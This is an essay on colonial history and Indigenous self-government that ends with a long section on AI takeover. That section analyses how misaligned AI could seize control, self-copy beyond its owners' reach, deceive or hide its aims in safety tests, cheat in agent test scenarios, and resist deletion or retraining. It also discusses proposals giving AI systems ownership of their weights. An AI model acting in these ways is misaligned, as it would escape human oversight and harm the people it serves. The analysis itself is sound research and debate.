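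Chandler and Lalonde then recorded which of six advantages each community had: a measure of self-government, early steps taken to claim its traditional land, some control over its schools, some control over its health services, some control over its police and fire services, and a building for cultural activities. Communities with none of the six had 137.5 youth suicides a year per 100,000 young people, while communities with all six had no youth suicides. Self-government made the largest difference. The rate was about 18 in communities that had it and 121 in those that didn't.

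The zero is weaker evidence than it seems because the communities were small. In a community with 100 young people, a rate of 137.5 would mean an average of about 0.7 suicides in five years, and about half of such communities would have none by chance. But chance can't easily explain the whole pattern, since rates generally fell as the number of advantages rose, and Chandler and Lalonde found something similar for 1993 to 2000.

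It is harder to establish that self-government reduced suicides, because communities did not gain it at random. A community with less grief and more trusted leaders may find it easier to take over a school or fight a land claim, and may have fewer suicides for the same reasons. Records of the same communities before and after they gained control would be better evidence. Even so, the study makes it hard to blame the suicides on Indigenous ancestry or on contact with a richer society, because all of the communities shared both.

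### Who governs a reservation

Economists have found some evidence that reservations in the United States benefit from self-government. Under the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, residents of each reservation voted on whether to accept a new system of government, which usually came with a constitution that federal officials had helped write and continued to supervise. Dustin Frye and Dominic Parker (2021) found that reservations that rejected the act did better economically in the long run. The act may not explain the whole difference, because voters may have rejected it where they already had a government that worked.

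In the 19th century the United States often forced several bands that had governed themselves separately to share one reservation. Christian Dippel (2014) found that these reservations had incomes about 30 per cent lower in 2000 than those whose bands had a history of shared government. Officials might have put the poorest bands together, which could also explain the gap, so Dippel used gold and silver rushes as an instrument. The government was keener to crowd people onto fewer reservations where miners wanted the land. The instrument isn't perfect, since a mining rush could also ruin people directly.

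Much of this gap opened only after the 1980s, when the federal government transferred more power to reservation governments. Federal control had apparently limited the effect of the old divisions. The transfer helped less on reservations where outsiders had already decided who would have to share power.

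## Why did some weaker societies keep their independence or recover?

In 1914 Japan, Siam and Ethiopia still made their own laws. Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 20,000 people, still had its own king and land, although Britain managed its foreign affairs. Most of their neighbours were colonies by then. All four had faced a large capability gap, so the gap alone can't explain why the neighbours lost their independence. It is harder to tell whether the survivors made better decisions or had better luck.

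### Which countries Europeans colonised

Countries with a long history of farming and statehood, and with more advanced technology in 1500, were less likely to become Western European colonies, as Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016), in *Who was colonized and when?*, found. Those that did become colonies tended to do so later. An earlier version of the study, Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein's *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (2012), covers 111 countries outside Europe, of which Western Europeans colonised 92. It uses a logit model, which combines a country's characteristics into a score, z, and turns the score into a probability:

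probability of colonisation = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For example, a score of 2 gives a probability of 88 per cent. If a longer history of statehood lowers the score to 1, the probability falls to 73 per cent.

The study scores its models on a scale where 0 means no better than giving every country the same odds and 1 means perfect prediction. The model using only farming, statehood and technology scored 0.25, the one using only geography and disease scored about 0.50, and the one using everything scored 0.56. Distance from Europe, especially over land, and distance from the equator both protected countries. In the 2012 version, malaria delayed colonisation but didn't clearly prevent it. The 2016 version finds that disease affected both whether and when countries were colonised, though this result depends more on which countries are in the sample.

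Other foreign powers ruled many of the 19 countries that escaped Western European rule. Seven belonged to the Russian Empire and later the Soviet Union, and Japan ruled Korea and Taiwan. Ertan and colleagues found similar results when they excluded the former Soviet countries. They count Ethiopia as a colony because Italy occupied it from 1936 to 1941, but treating it as never colonised changes their results little.

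Having a state gave a society little protection by itself. The Incas had one, and Pizarro took it over by capturing its ruler. Ertan and colleagues argue that states could resist if they also had technology close to Europe's, as the Ottomans and the Chinese did in 1500. Broadstreet's *How Colonialism Changed the World* credits political stability and legitimacy instead. That can't be the whole explanation either, because Japan stayed independent even though its government fell in a civil war fifteen years after American warships arrived.

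### Japan and Vietnam

Japan and Vietnam both had old, literate governments that restricted foreign trade and persecuted Christians. France and Spain attacked Vietnam in 1858, after it executed missionaries. Vietnam gave up three southern provinces in 1862 and had to pay an indemnity while fighting rebels in the north. France controlled the whole country by 1885.

Japan had more time to learn. Dutch traders at Nagasaki had told Japanese officials how badly Britain beat China in the war of 1839–42. After 1853, wars in Crimea, India and the United States kept the strongest navies busy, and China was a more attractive market. After foreign ships shelled two rebellious domains in 1863 and 1864, the domains' leaders gave up trying to expel foreigners and bought modern ships and rifles. They overthrew the shogun's government in 1868 and soon introduced conscription and a national land tax.

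Japan kept its independence partly because of its existing institutions and its leaders' willingness to learn, the reasons historians usually give. Vietnam's court also debated reform, but it did so with a French army already in the country.

### Siam and Burma

Burma fought three wars against Britain and lost its last territory in 1885. Siam gave in early, signing a treaty in 1855 that kept its tariffs low and let British subjects be tried by their own consul. King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, then replaced hereditary local lords with salaried officials.

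Siam also lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of its central river basin. This agreement protected only the centre. French gunboats had forced their way up to Bangkok in 1893, and between then and 1909 Siam gave up what is now Laos, western Cambodia and four Malay states.

Rivalry between outside powers could also hasten a conquest. Burma's last king sought closer ties with France, and Britain annexed his kingdom partly to keep the French out. Siam benefited because Britain and France were each unwilling to let the other have it, but neither wanted it enough to fight a war.

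### Ethiopia and Sudan

In 1889 the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy. The Amharic text allowed him to use Italy as a go-between with other governments, but the Italian text required him to, which would have made Ethiopia a protectorate. Menelik renounced the treaty and bought rifles from several European countries, including Italy. At Adwa in 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, destroyed an Italian-led army of some 17,000.

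Two years later, at Omdurman, the Sudanese lost to a British-led army. They too had a state and a large army, but few of their guns were modern and they had no European supplier. Ethiopia was also fortunate that its main enemy was Italy. The Sudanese faced Britain, which was much richer and built a railway across the desert to supply its troops.

Disease did little to protect Ethiopia. Malaria is rare in the highlands where most people lived, and a cattle plague that came in with imported animals had caused a terrible famine a few years before Adwa. Menelik also used his new rifles to conquer peoples to the south, and ivory, coffee and slaves from their lands helped pay for more rifles.

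Buying arms protected Ethiopia only while other countries would sell them. When Italy prepared to invade again in 1935, Britain and France refused to supply either side, which hurt Ethiopia far more because Italy made its own weapons. Italian troops took the capital in 1936 after using aircraft and poison gas. Ethiopia regained its independence in 1941 with British help, after Italy entered the Second World War.

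### Tonga and Hawaii

In both Tonga and Hawaii, a chief with European guns united the islands, and his kingdom adopted a constitution and won recognition from European powers. But from 1850 Hawaii let foreigners buy land, and sugar planters acquired much of it. By 1890 disease and the import of plantation workers had made Native Hawaiians a minority. In 1893 a group made up mostly of businessmen of American and European descent overthrew the queen while American marines stood nearby, and the United States annexed the islands in 1898.

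Tonga's constitution of 1875 banned land sales, so no class of foreign landowners emerged to demand a change of government. Rivalry between Britain and Germany also helped, since Britain took over Tonga's foreign relations in 1900 partly to keep Germany out. The land law was a sensible precaution, but it probably mattered less than people think. Outsiders had less reason to take Tonga because it had no harbour as valuable as Pearl Harbor and little land suitable for large sugar estates.

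### How the Comanche gained from the horse

The Comanche, a people of the southern Great Plains, benefited for over a century from horses, which Europeans had brought to the Americas. They obtained them after 1680, when the Pueblo peoples drove the Spaniards out of New Mexico and traded away the Spaniards' herds. By the 1710s the Comanche had enough horses to invade the plains, according to *The Rise and Fall of Plains Indian Horse Cultures* (Hämäläinen, 2003). By the early 1760s they had driven out nearly all the Apache there, whose riverside gardens made them easy to find and attack.

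In the early 19th century an average Comanche family owned about 35 horses and mules, five or six times as many as it needed for hunting and travel. At a single fair in 1847, the Comanche reportedly sold 1,500 mules for goods worth $75,000. Horses had an advantage over muskets because they fed on grass and reproduced, while muskets needed imported powder.

In *The Comanche Empire*, Hämäläinen describes the Comanche as an empire that eclipsed its European rivals, an interpretation that La Vie des idées (2014) calls revisionist. The word "empire" fits only loosely, since the Comanche wanted goods from their neighbours but did not want to govern them. Much of their wealth came from raids on northern Mexico, where they took livestock and hundreds of captives, whom they put to work as slaves.

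The large horse herds eventually weakened the Comanche. Horses competed with bison for the grass and shelter of the river valleys in winter, and the Comanche let other nations hunt on their land in return for trade. *Bison Ecology and Bison Diplomacy* (Flores, 1991) reports that a Spanish governor of New Mexico had urged them to give up hunting bison because the bison could run out. Without enough food, the Comanche could no longer recover from epidemics. Their numbers fell from about 20,000 in the 1820s to fewer than 5,000 in the 1860s.

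Hämäläinen (2016), in *Reconstructing the Great Plains*, puts more weight on a severe drought that began in the mid-1840s. When it ended, the Comanche recovered much of their power even though there were few of them. The United States was busy controlling Texas after the Civil War, so the Comanche raided Texan ranches and sold the cattle in New Mexico. By 1867 their raids and trade covered an area 800 miles long and 500 miles wide. In 1872 there were still plenty of bison on the southern plains.

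This recovery suggests that horses and drought had weakened the Comanche but not destroyed them. Their independence ended when American hide hunters, whom the army protected and supplied, killed nearly all the southern bison by the autumn of 1874. Soldiers then attacked through the winter and killed the horses they captured. The Comanche could adapt to a drought or a poor trading season, but not to losing their food and transport within about a year.

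### Treaties that depended on bison

The Comanche also had treaties with the United States. In 1865 the United States offered to confirm their title to more than 140,000 square miles if they allowed army forts there. About 40,000 of those nominally belonged to Texas, which had just lost the Civil War, so the federal government gave up little by making the offer.

Two years later the government wanted a railway route. A new treaty gave the Comanche yearly payments, a small reservation and the right to hunt on their old lands south of the Arkansas River as long as there were enough bison to "justify the chase". American officials regarded this as temporary permission. For the Comanche, as Hämäläinen explains, the right to hunt on land meant owning it. The treaty right would end when the bison were gone, and the United States did not stop its own citizens from killing them.

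In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations. Existing treaties remained valid, but from then on the government could deal with Native nations by passing laws, which did not need their consent.

### Tlaxcala's privileges

Tlaxcala got more lasting rewards for its alliance with Cortés. The Spanish Crown kept the province under royal authority, promised in 1535 never to give it to a colonist, and let an Indigenous council run local affairs. In 1591 some 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to settle on Mexico's northern frontier in return for further privileges, including freedom from tribute and the right to ride horses.

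Service in the war did not guarantee such treatment. The neighbouring city of Huejotzingo had also fought for Cortés, but it came under a colonist's encomienda. In 1560 its council wrote to the king to complain that its tribute had risen steeply despite everything it had done for Spain. Tlaxcala had contributed more and was better at reminding the Crown of its service, repeatedly sending delegations to do so. The Crown also feared that powerful colonists would become independent lords, so it wanted to keep a loyal province out of their control.

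The privileges weakened as the Crown needed Tlaxcalan soldiers less. Epidemics reduced the population, Spaniards acquired land in the province despite royal bans, and officials imposed new taxes. But Tlaxcala kept its council and its own territory throughout the colonial period, and it is now Mexico's smallest state.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

More than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, nearly all in its Māori version. The English text transferred sovereignty to Britain, while the Māori text transferred *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and guaranteed the chiefs *tino rangatiratanga*, full authority over their lands and villages. Many chiefs therefore probably thought they were accepting a governor for the settlers while continuing to rule their own people.

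Only about 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand at the time, so British officials needed Māori cooperation. By about 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori, and the government went to war over land soon afterwards. In 1877 the chief justice called the treaty "a simple nullity".

The treaty regained some force a century later, although Māori had not become a military threat again. Their population had recovered to several hundred thousand as medical care and living conditions improved. They could vote and had their own seats in parliament, and in the 1970s many joined large protests over land. Parliament set up a tribunal in 1975 to hear complaints about breaches of the treaty, and from 1985 the tribunal could consider events dating back to 1840. Governments have since returned some land and paid compensation, usually a small part of what Māori lost.

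Under all of these treaties, the stronger party was most likely to keep its promises while it needed the weaker one as soldiers, neighbours or allies. Once that need passed, enforcement depended on whether someone with power over the settlers, such as a king or an electorate, had a reason to act. Good wording couldn't replace either condition, but a written promise gave Tlaxcalans and Māori something to appeal to later.

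### Should isolated peoples stay isolated?

Other peoples have tried to avoid outsiders altogether. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a survey by the London campaign group Survival International, counts at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Since 1987, Brazil has had a policy of not seeking contact, according to The Independent's *Forced contact with Amazon people would be 'genocide', tribe warns*.

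In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) tested whether such policies keep people safe. They used satellite images to measure the forest clearings of eight isolated groups in and around the Amazon over 10 to 14 years. One group of roughly 400 people had cleared about 50 hectares and was growing. The other seven had each cleared between 2.6 and 13.3 hectares, which implies fewer than 120 people per group at about nine people per hectare. None of these seven showed sizeable growth.

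Walker and colleagues recommend contacting a group if it isn't growing and a government can provide doctors, interpreters, food, secure land rights and long-term medical care. If the government can't, they recommend improving its plans and protecting the group's land in the meantime. They would leave growing groups alone and monitor them from a distance.

The evidence shows that the groups are small, but statistical tests found no clear downward trend in any of the seven. There were still worrying signs. One village, near gold-mining camps, was empty by late 2014, and a group of about 40 people made contact that year after its clearings had shrunk.

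Critics had already attacked the proposal in 2015, when Walker and Hill made it in an editorial in *Science*. The journalist Griffin reported that experts at FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, called it a violation of people's right to determine their own lives. The experts also warned, in Brazzil, that "there is never absolute control in contact situations". *Isolated tribes* (2015), a letter to *Science*, argued that oil companies, loggers and governments would use planned contact to gain access to the land. This danger is probably the most serious, because doctors can give only limited help to people whose forest is disappearing.

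Walker and colleagues reply that isolation is seldom a free choice. In their interviews, people contacted in the past said they had stayed hidden mostly because they feared extermination and slavery, and that they wanted steel tools. The interviews could not include people who had died after contact. If fear keeps people hidden, keeping armed intruders out would also give them more choice.

Some of Survival International's figures should also be read with caution. It puts deaths from disease at more than 80 per cent of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. Hamilton and colleagues found a much smaller average population fall among the groups that survived, and almost nobody died in the two Aché contacts where carers stayed. The 80 per cent figure is therefore a reason to fear careless contact but a poor forecast of deaths in a well-run one. Its warning that almost half of the groups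 could disappear within ten years is a judgement about threats such as logging and mining, not a projection from population counts.

On 16 November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá people approached a government post in the Brazilian state of Maranhão. They apparently asked for yams and took them back into the forest (ABC News, *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety*, 2026). The government sent health workers and repeated that it does not encourage contact but leaves the decision to the Awá. Members of the group kept appearing in the following days (Rao, *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*, 2026). Rao thinks the destruction of their forest probably drove them out, but nobody has established the reason.

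The Awá visit shows why a no-contact policy also needs a medical team on standby, since isolated people may come out uninvited. Both sides want governments to keep loggers and miners out, and neither thinks governments do this well enough now.

### How much was in the weaker party's hands

Several conditions helped in more than one place, but few of them were wholly under the weaker party's control.

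| Condition | Where it helped | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| A government that could tax and command | Japan, Siam, Ethiopia, Tonga | The weaker party, but only over many years |
| Time to learn before an invasion | Japan, the Mapuche | Mostly outsiders |
| Modern weapons | Japan, Ethiopia | Buyers and sellers together |
| Rivalry between outside powers | Siam, Tonga | Mostly outsiders |
| Distance or disease | Tropical Africa until the mid-19th century | Nobody |
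| Limits on land sales | Tonga | The weaker party, while it governed itself |
| A power that could restrain settlers | Tlaxcala, Māori since 1975 | Mostly the stronger party |

The weaker party could largely bring about only two of the seven conditions itself: a working government and limits on land sales. It could influence some of the others, as Menelik did by buying from several countries and Tlaxcala did by petitioning the king.

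Good decisions were often not enough to preserve independence. King Mindon of Burma, who reigned from 1853 to 1878, reformed taxes, built factories and sent students to Europe, much as the rulers of Siam and Japan did. But Britain had already taken Burma's coast, so his kingdom could import weapons by sea only with British permission. Britain conquered the kingdom seven years after he died.

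## Could AI systems take control from humanity as conquerors did?

Some researchers think AI could soon make humanity the weaker party. Modern AI systems learn from huge amounts of text and other data. Their makers train them to follow instructions but don't write their behaviour line by line, so a system may pursue aims that neither its makers nor its users intended. Researchers call such systems misaligned. An "aim" here is whatever a system reliably works towards, whether or not it has feelings. Some researchers fear that misaligned systems could carry out a takeover, which means seizing lasting control over a society against its members' will. People could also attempt a takeover using obedient AI systems, but that is a different danger.

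### The argument from the conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly with only a modest advantage. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque each began with a tiny share of the world's resources and limited knowledge of the places they invaded. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly. They also quarrelled with their own side, and Cortés had to defeat a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him.

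Kokotajlo doubts that technology fully explains the conquerors' success. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably wouldn't have taken over Mexico. Kokotajlo thinks they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Spaniards and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. An AI system would have no such experience, but greater intelligence might make up for it. Such a system might then take control without miraculous weapons, using better software for drones, hacking and propaganda, along with about as large an advantage in cunning as Cortés had.

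Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Europeans conquered the Americas, where people lacked immunity, centuries before they conquered most of Africa, where people had it. If Barnett was right, the conquests are evidence of the danger of engineered pandemics, but weak evidence that a small advantage in skill is enough to take control. Kokotajlo replied that disease hadn't helped Albuquerque. He added that even if it had removed nine tenths of the Aztecs' and Incas' strength, a force that had seemed able to conquer a region 10,000 times its size could still conquer one 1,000 times its size. Barnett thought this calculation was far too mechanical, because a state that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command and be unable to fight at all.

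Kokotajlo at first made a partial concession by adding a caveat to the post, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." Kokotajlo withdrew it in a later edit, after reading three long history books and deciding that the original claims had been correct.

The history mostly supports Kokotajlo on disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had entered it, held its ruler hostage and fled. The disease killed his allies as well as his enemies. Barnett's African example has another explanation, since malaria kept European armies out of the interior until they had quinine.

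But dropping the caveat altogether was a mistake, because the conquerors relied heavily on divisions among their opponents. By the last siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 83 Indigenous soldiers for every Spaniard, so the winning force was large. Kokotajlo credits such alliances largely to Spanish cunning, but Tlaxcala had been fighting the Aztecs for decades before the Spanish arrived. He also claims that the conquistadors had few failures, which overlooks Narváez's failed expedition to Florida and the long war against the Mapuche.

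The more defensible lesson is that a small group with a modest advantage can take over a society if many people in that society help. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, for example, a human faction with AI advisers defeats the other factions. By the end of the conflict, the advisers are the real rulers, because the people who obey them suppress those who don't.

### Recent versions of the comparison

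James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, pairs thirteen dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with historical cases. Miller expects superintelligence to have a much larger advantage than Cortés or Pizarro had. Miller concludes from Peru that an invader needs to capture only a few levers of power, after which a society's own chain of command works for the invader. This fits Peru, but the Mapuche had no central government to capture. Nearly all of Miller's examples of takeover succeeded, so they can't show how often such attempts fail.

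Lobo's *The Silicon Conquistadors* compares humanity with the Aztecs or the Māori just before contact, except that this time the newcomers are made from people's own data. The two precedents are very different, since the Aztec capital fell little more than two years after Cortés landed, whereas Māori governed themselves for 71 years after Cook's arrival. Lobo also expects that some people would help AI systems subjugate others for their own gain, as some Indigenous leaders helped colonisers. This is probably the most useful part of the comparison, because Cortés depended heavily on allies.

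The bleakest forecast is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think people would lose control of superhuman AI by default. Lawfare quotes their conclusion that if anyone builds it with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Their claim concerns a far larger gap than the one between Spaniards and Aztecs, so it doesn't depend on the dispute about smallpox. An AI system that has uses for land and energy but none for people would be more like settlers who wanted land than conquerors who lived off tribute and so needed living subjects.

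### People train these systems

AI developers choose what their systems learn from, can test them before release, and can retrain or delete them if they misbehave. No society facing conquest had anything like this advantage. The Aztecs, for example, had no say in how Cortés grew up. But the value of the developers' advantage depends on how well the training and tests work.

So far they work imperfectly. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), a law review article by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, discusses early evidence from experiments in the winter of 2024–25. Leading models of the time, now long out of date, deceived people when that served the goal they had been given, or concealed their aims during safety tests.

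The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It records how often current AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, cheat in 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
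| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An agent that cheats on a task is not doing what its user intended, so cheating is misalignment on a small scale. It is far less serious than seizing power, though, and models may behave differently in ordinary use. Some of the strongest models cheated least, which suggests that misbehaviour doesn't simply increase with capability. But they may have cheated less because they were better at recognising that they were being tested.

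### Hardware and copies

People control the hardware that AI systems run on and can switch it off, which is probably humanity's greatest advantage over the societies that Europeans conquered. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI system needs computing power to pursue any aim, and that humans currently own all the computers. Cortés also relied on supplies from elsewhere, but the Aztecs couldn't stop the ships that brought them.

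The legal right to switch something off may be hard to use, however. Miller gives the example of OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, as it was entitled to do. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. A government might find it just as hard to switch off an AI system that ran its hospitals and power grid. People would also lose the ability to switch a system off if it copied itself to machines its owner didn't control.

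Copying is an advantage no conqueror had. Cortés landed with about 500 men and had to wait for ships to bring more, whereas a trained AI system can run as many copies as the available chips and electricity allow. If one copy is misaligned, the others probably are too. For the same reason, developers who find a fault in one copy have found it in all of them, which could make it easier to fix if they catch it early.

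### Several systems with different aims

Many people hope that rival AI systems would keep one another in check. *Against Coercion* (2026) relies on this hope and predicts several distinct systems in different countries instead of a single dominant one.

The history of conquest gives only limited support for the idea that rivalry among stronger parties protects weaker ones. Rivalry between Britain and France helped Siam, but the conquistadors fought one another and still won, and European governments divided Africa largely by negotiation. AI systems might find such agreements even easier to make. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that they may be able to make credible commitments to one another that humans cannot.

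### Newcomers from inside society

People build AI systems themselves, whereas conquerors came from overseas, and this difference both helps and harms people. A system trained on human writing has far more information about its makers' languages, laws and quarrels than Pizarro had about Peru. It also doesn't need to invade, because people bring it into their offices and laboratories.

People have more time to study AI than the Incas had to study their conquerors. The Inca emperor Atahualpa knew almost nothing about the Spaniards when they captured him, whereas researchers have for years tested each generation of AI systems and can pass on what they learn. Governments can also make rules before a dangerous system exists.

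The British East India Company, another of Miller's examples, may therefore be a better precedent than Cortés. It came to India to trade, and gradually acquired an army, tax revenues and courts. Similarly, officials could hand decisions to an AI system one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer run the country without it. But the Company's directors and soldiers knew they were acquiring territory, and they fought battles to get it. A gradual transfer of control to AI might involve no battles, so people might not know when to resist.

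### The gap in late 2026

People can sometimes close a gap in capability by learning from a more capable opponent. Māori redesigned their forts for musket fire within a generation, and the Mapuche became skilled horsemen. They could do this because they were as intelligent as the Europeans. If an AI system's advantage came from intelligence far beyond the human range, people couldn't catch up by copying its tools, though they might still get help from other AI systems.

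In some kinds of work the gap is already large. In the first days of December 2026, AI models settled two famous problems in mathematics. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes the five-page paper in which Anthropic's Claude answered a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the shapes of spaces.

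People still direct much of the work in AI laboratories. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The laboratory also saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Lawfare describes the automation of AI research by AI as one route to a much larger capability gap. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported.

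In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and its performance on open-ended tasks. Taking control from humanity would be an extremely open-ended task.

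This argument is a good reason not to assume that a model could run a country because it can prove a theorem. It is less reassuring about the future. Cortés was not better than the Aztecs at everything, and a system that was excellent at hacking and persuasion might not need to be good at much else to take control, particularly if it had human allies.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Many conquests began with a bargain, and people and AI systems might be able to reach a better one. Sceptics often reply that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is because humans and ants can't communicate, whereas people and AI systems can. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which might cost $3. A colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for perhaps $5 a day, and ants would be even more useful inside pipes. Humans would gladly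 pay for this work if they could explain the offer to the ants.

Grace adds that even someone with no useful skills has something to sell, because a stronger party may find it easier to pay people to move out of the way than to kill them. But Grace concedes that ants can do things humans can't, while AI systems may eventually be able to do everything humans do.

Communication makes trade possible, but the history of contact suggests that a stronger party also needs a reason to prefer trade to force, since it can also use communication to give orders. Spaniards could tell the Taíno what they wanted, and they forced the Taíno to dig for gold. The United States told the Cherokee to move, and a quarter of them died.

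### Contracts and property for AI

Salib and Goldstein propose using law to provide that reason. They consider AI systems that can do most human jobs and carry out long-term plans. Under current law, such a system would be its developer's property. If the developer found that the system's aims were slightly wrong, it would have a strong incentive to delete or retrain the system, which would have an incentive to resist. They describe the result in a table of illustrative payoffs, listing humanity's first and the AI system's second.

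| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humanity does not attack | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma that led Māori tribes to buy muskets, so both sides attack although both would prefer peace. To "attack" here means to try to destroy the other side or permanently remove its power.

A contract not to attack would be useless because a victim who had lost everything would have no court to turn to. Salib and Goldstein propose instead to give AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. A system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. In their example, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals both have gained more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring. A system with property would also have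 something to lose, so courts could punish it for breaking the law.

They would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private, since each of these could suddenly change the balance of power. They also argue that a right not to be switched off would do little by itself to keep the peace. That right would benefit AI systems at people's expense, so people would be tempted to withdraw it later.

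The calculation leaves out the possibility that future deals are worth less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein think that allowing for this would generally just mean more deals before peace paid off, but that isn't always true. If each deal is worth only a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of deals is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, a party that put the yearly chance of trade ending for good above about 20 per cent could expect to gain more from a surprise attack than from continuing to trade. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that peace depends on both sides being confident that it will last.

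Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even with these rights, each side would do best to attack if it expected the other to. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) gives reasons to expect such mistrust. AI systems' capabilities are hard to measure and their workings are hard to interpret, so the two sides could easily disagree about who would win. Commitments would also be a problem, because a party whose power is growing can't easily convince others that it will keep today's terms. Native nations found that a treaty could be worth little once the other side no longer needed them.

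### Peace on bad terms

Even a lasting peace could leave people badly off. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the case for compromise with a war in which each side has an even chance of winning and 20 per cent of all resources would be destroyed. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both gain from a peaceful division that gives each more than that. But if the AI side had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 76 per cent from war and humanity only 4 per cent. Humanity would then be better off accepting 5 per cent than fighting, even if it had owned everything before.

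Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, develops this point in a formal model. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which may be much less than it had before the two sides met. For an AI system that doesn't care about people at all, the model finds that trade can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

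θ < 1 − m

Here θ is the share of the system's full productivity that it could reach without human help, and m is the share of resources people need to live as well as they did before AI, or the share they need to keep doing the work the system relies on, whichever is larger.

Suppose AI made resources five times as productive in human hands. People would then need only a fifth of them to live as well as before, leaving four fifths for the system. If that fifth were also enough to maintain human workers and institutions, m would be 0.2. Once the system could reach 80 per cent of its full productivity without people, it would do at least as well by keeping all the resources.

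People could still get good terms if they could do enough damage. In the same example, they would have to be able to deprive a fully independent system of more than a fifth of what it could produce. Mohseni expects this to become harder as AI grows more capable, because the same damage would be a smaller share of a larger output. Both this and the expectation that AI will need people less are assumptions, not results of the model. If people kept finding new work that AI systems depended on, trade could continue to protect them. Otherwise, Mohseni concludes, they would be as well off as before only if the system cared enough about their welfare.

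Some proposals would give up part of the leverage people now have over AI systems. *Against Coercion* proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and of the computers they need to exist. That might make a system less afraid of its makers, but the makers would lose much of their control over the hardware. Justifying the proposal would require very strong evidence that the system could be trusted.

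Yoshua Bengio, Mustafa Suleyman, Max Tegmark and Yuval Harari have opposed AI rights partly because they fear that such rights would make dangerous systems harder to switch off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law could grant a system rights and still allow it to be switched off. Courts already let governments quarantine people or detain them before trial, and a pause that saves a system's weights and current state is similarly reversible. Alexander and Simon consider what the law should do if someone builds a system that qualifies as a person, and don't propose rights for today's systems. They argue that a system that did qualify might cooperate more readily with a temporary shutdown than with deletion. Their legal argument is plausible, but a court order would work only if people were still able to switch the system off.

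## Could the people who control AI dominate everyone else?

The people, companies and states that control how powerful AI systems are used could coerce other people or dominate them through institutions, even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. Past conquerors needed soldiers, tax collectors and workers, who could sometimes refuse to cooperate, but those who control AI might need far fewer of them.

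### Coups without soldiers

In March 1920 a right-wing group backed by rebel troops seized Berlin and declared itself the government of Germany. Civil servants ignored its orders, workers went on strike across the country, and the coup collapsed within a week. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup ended after three days.

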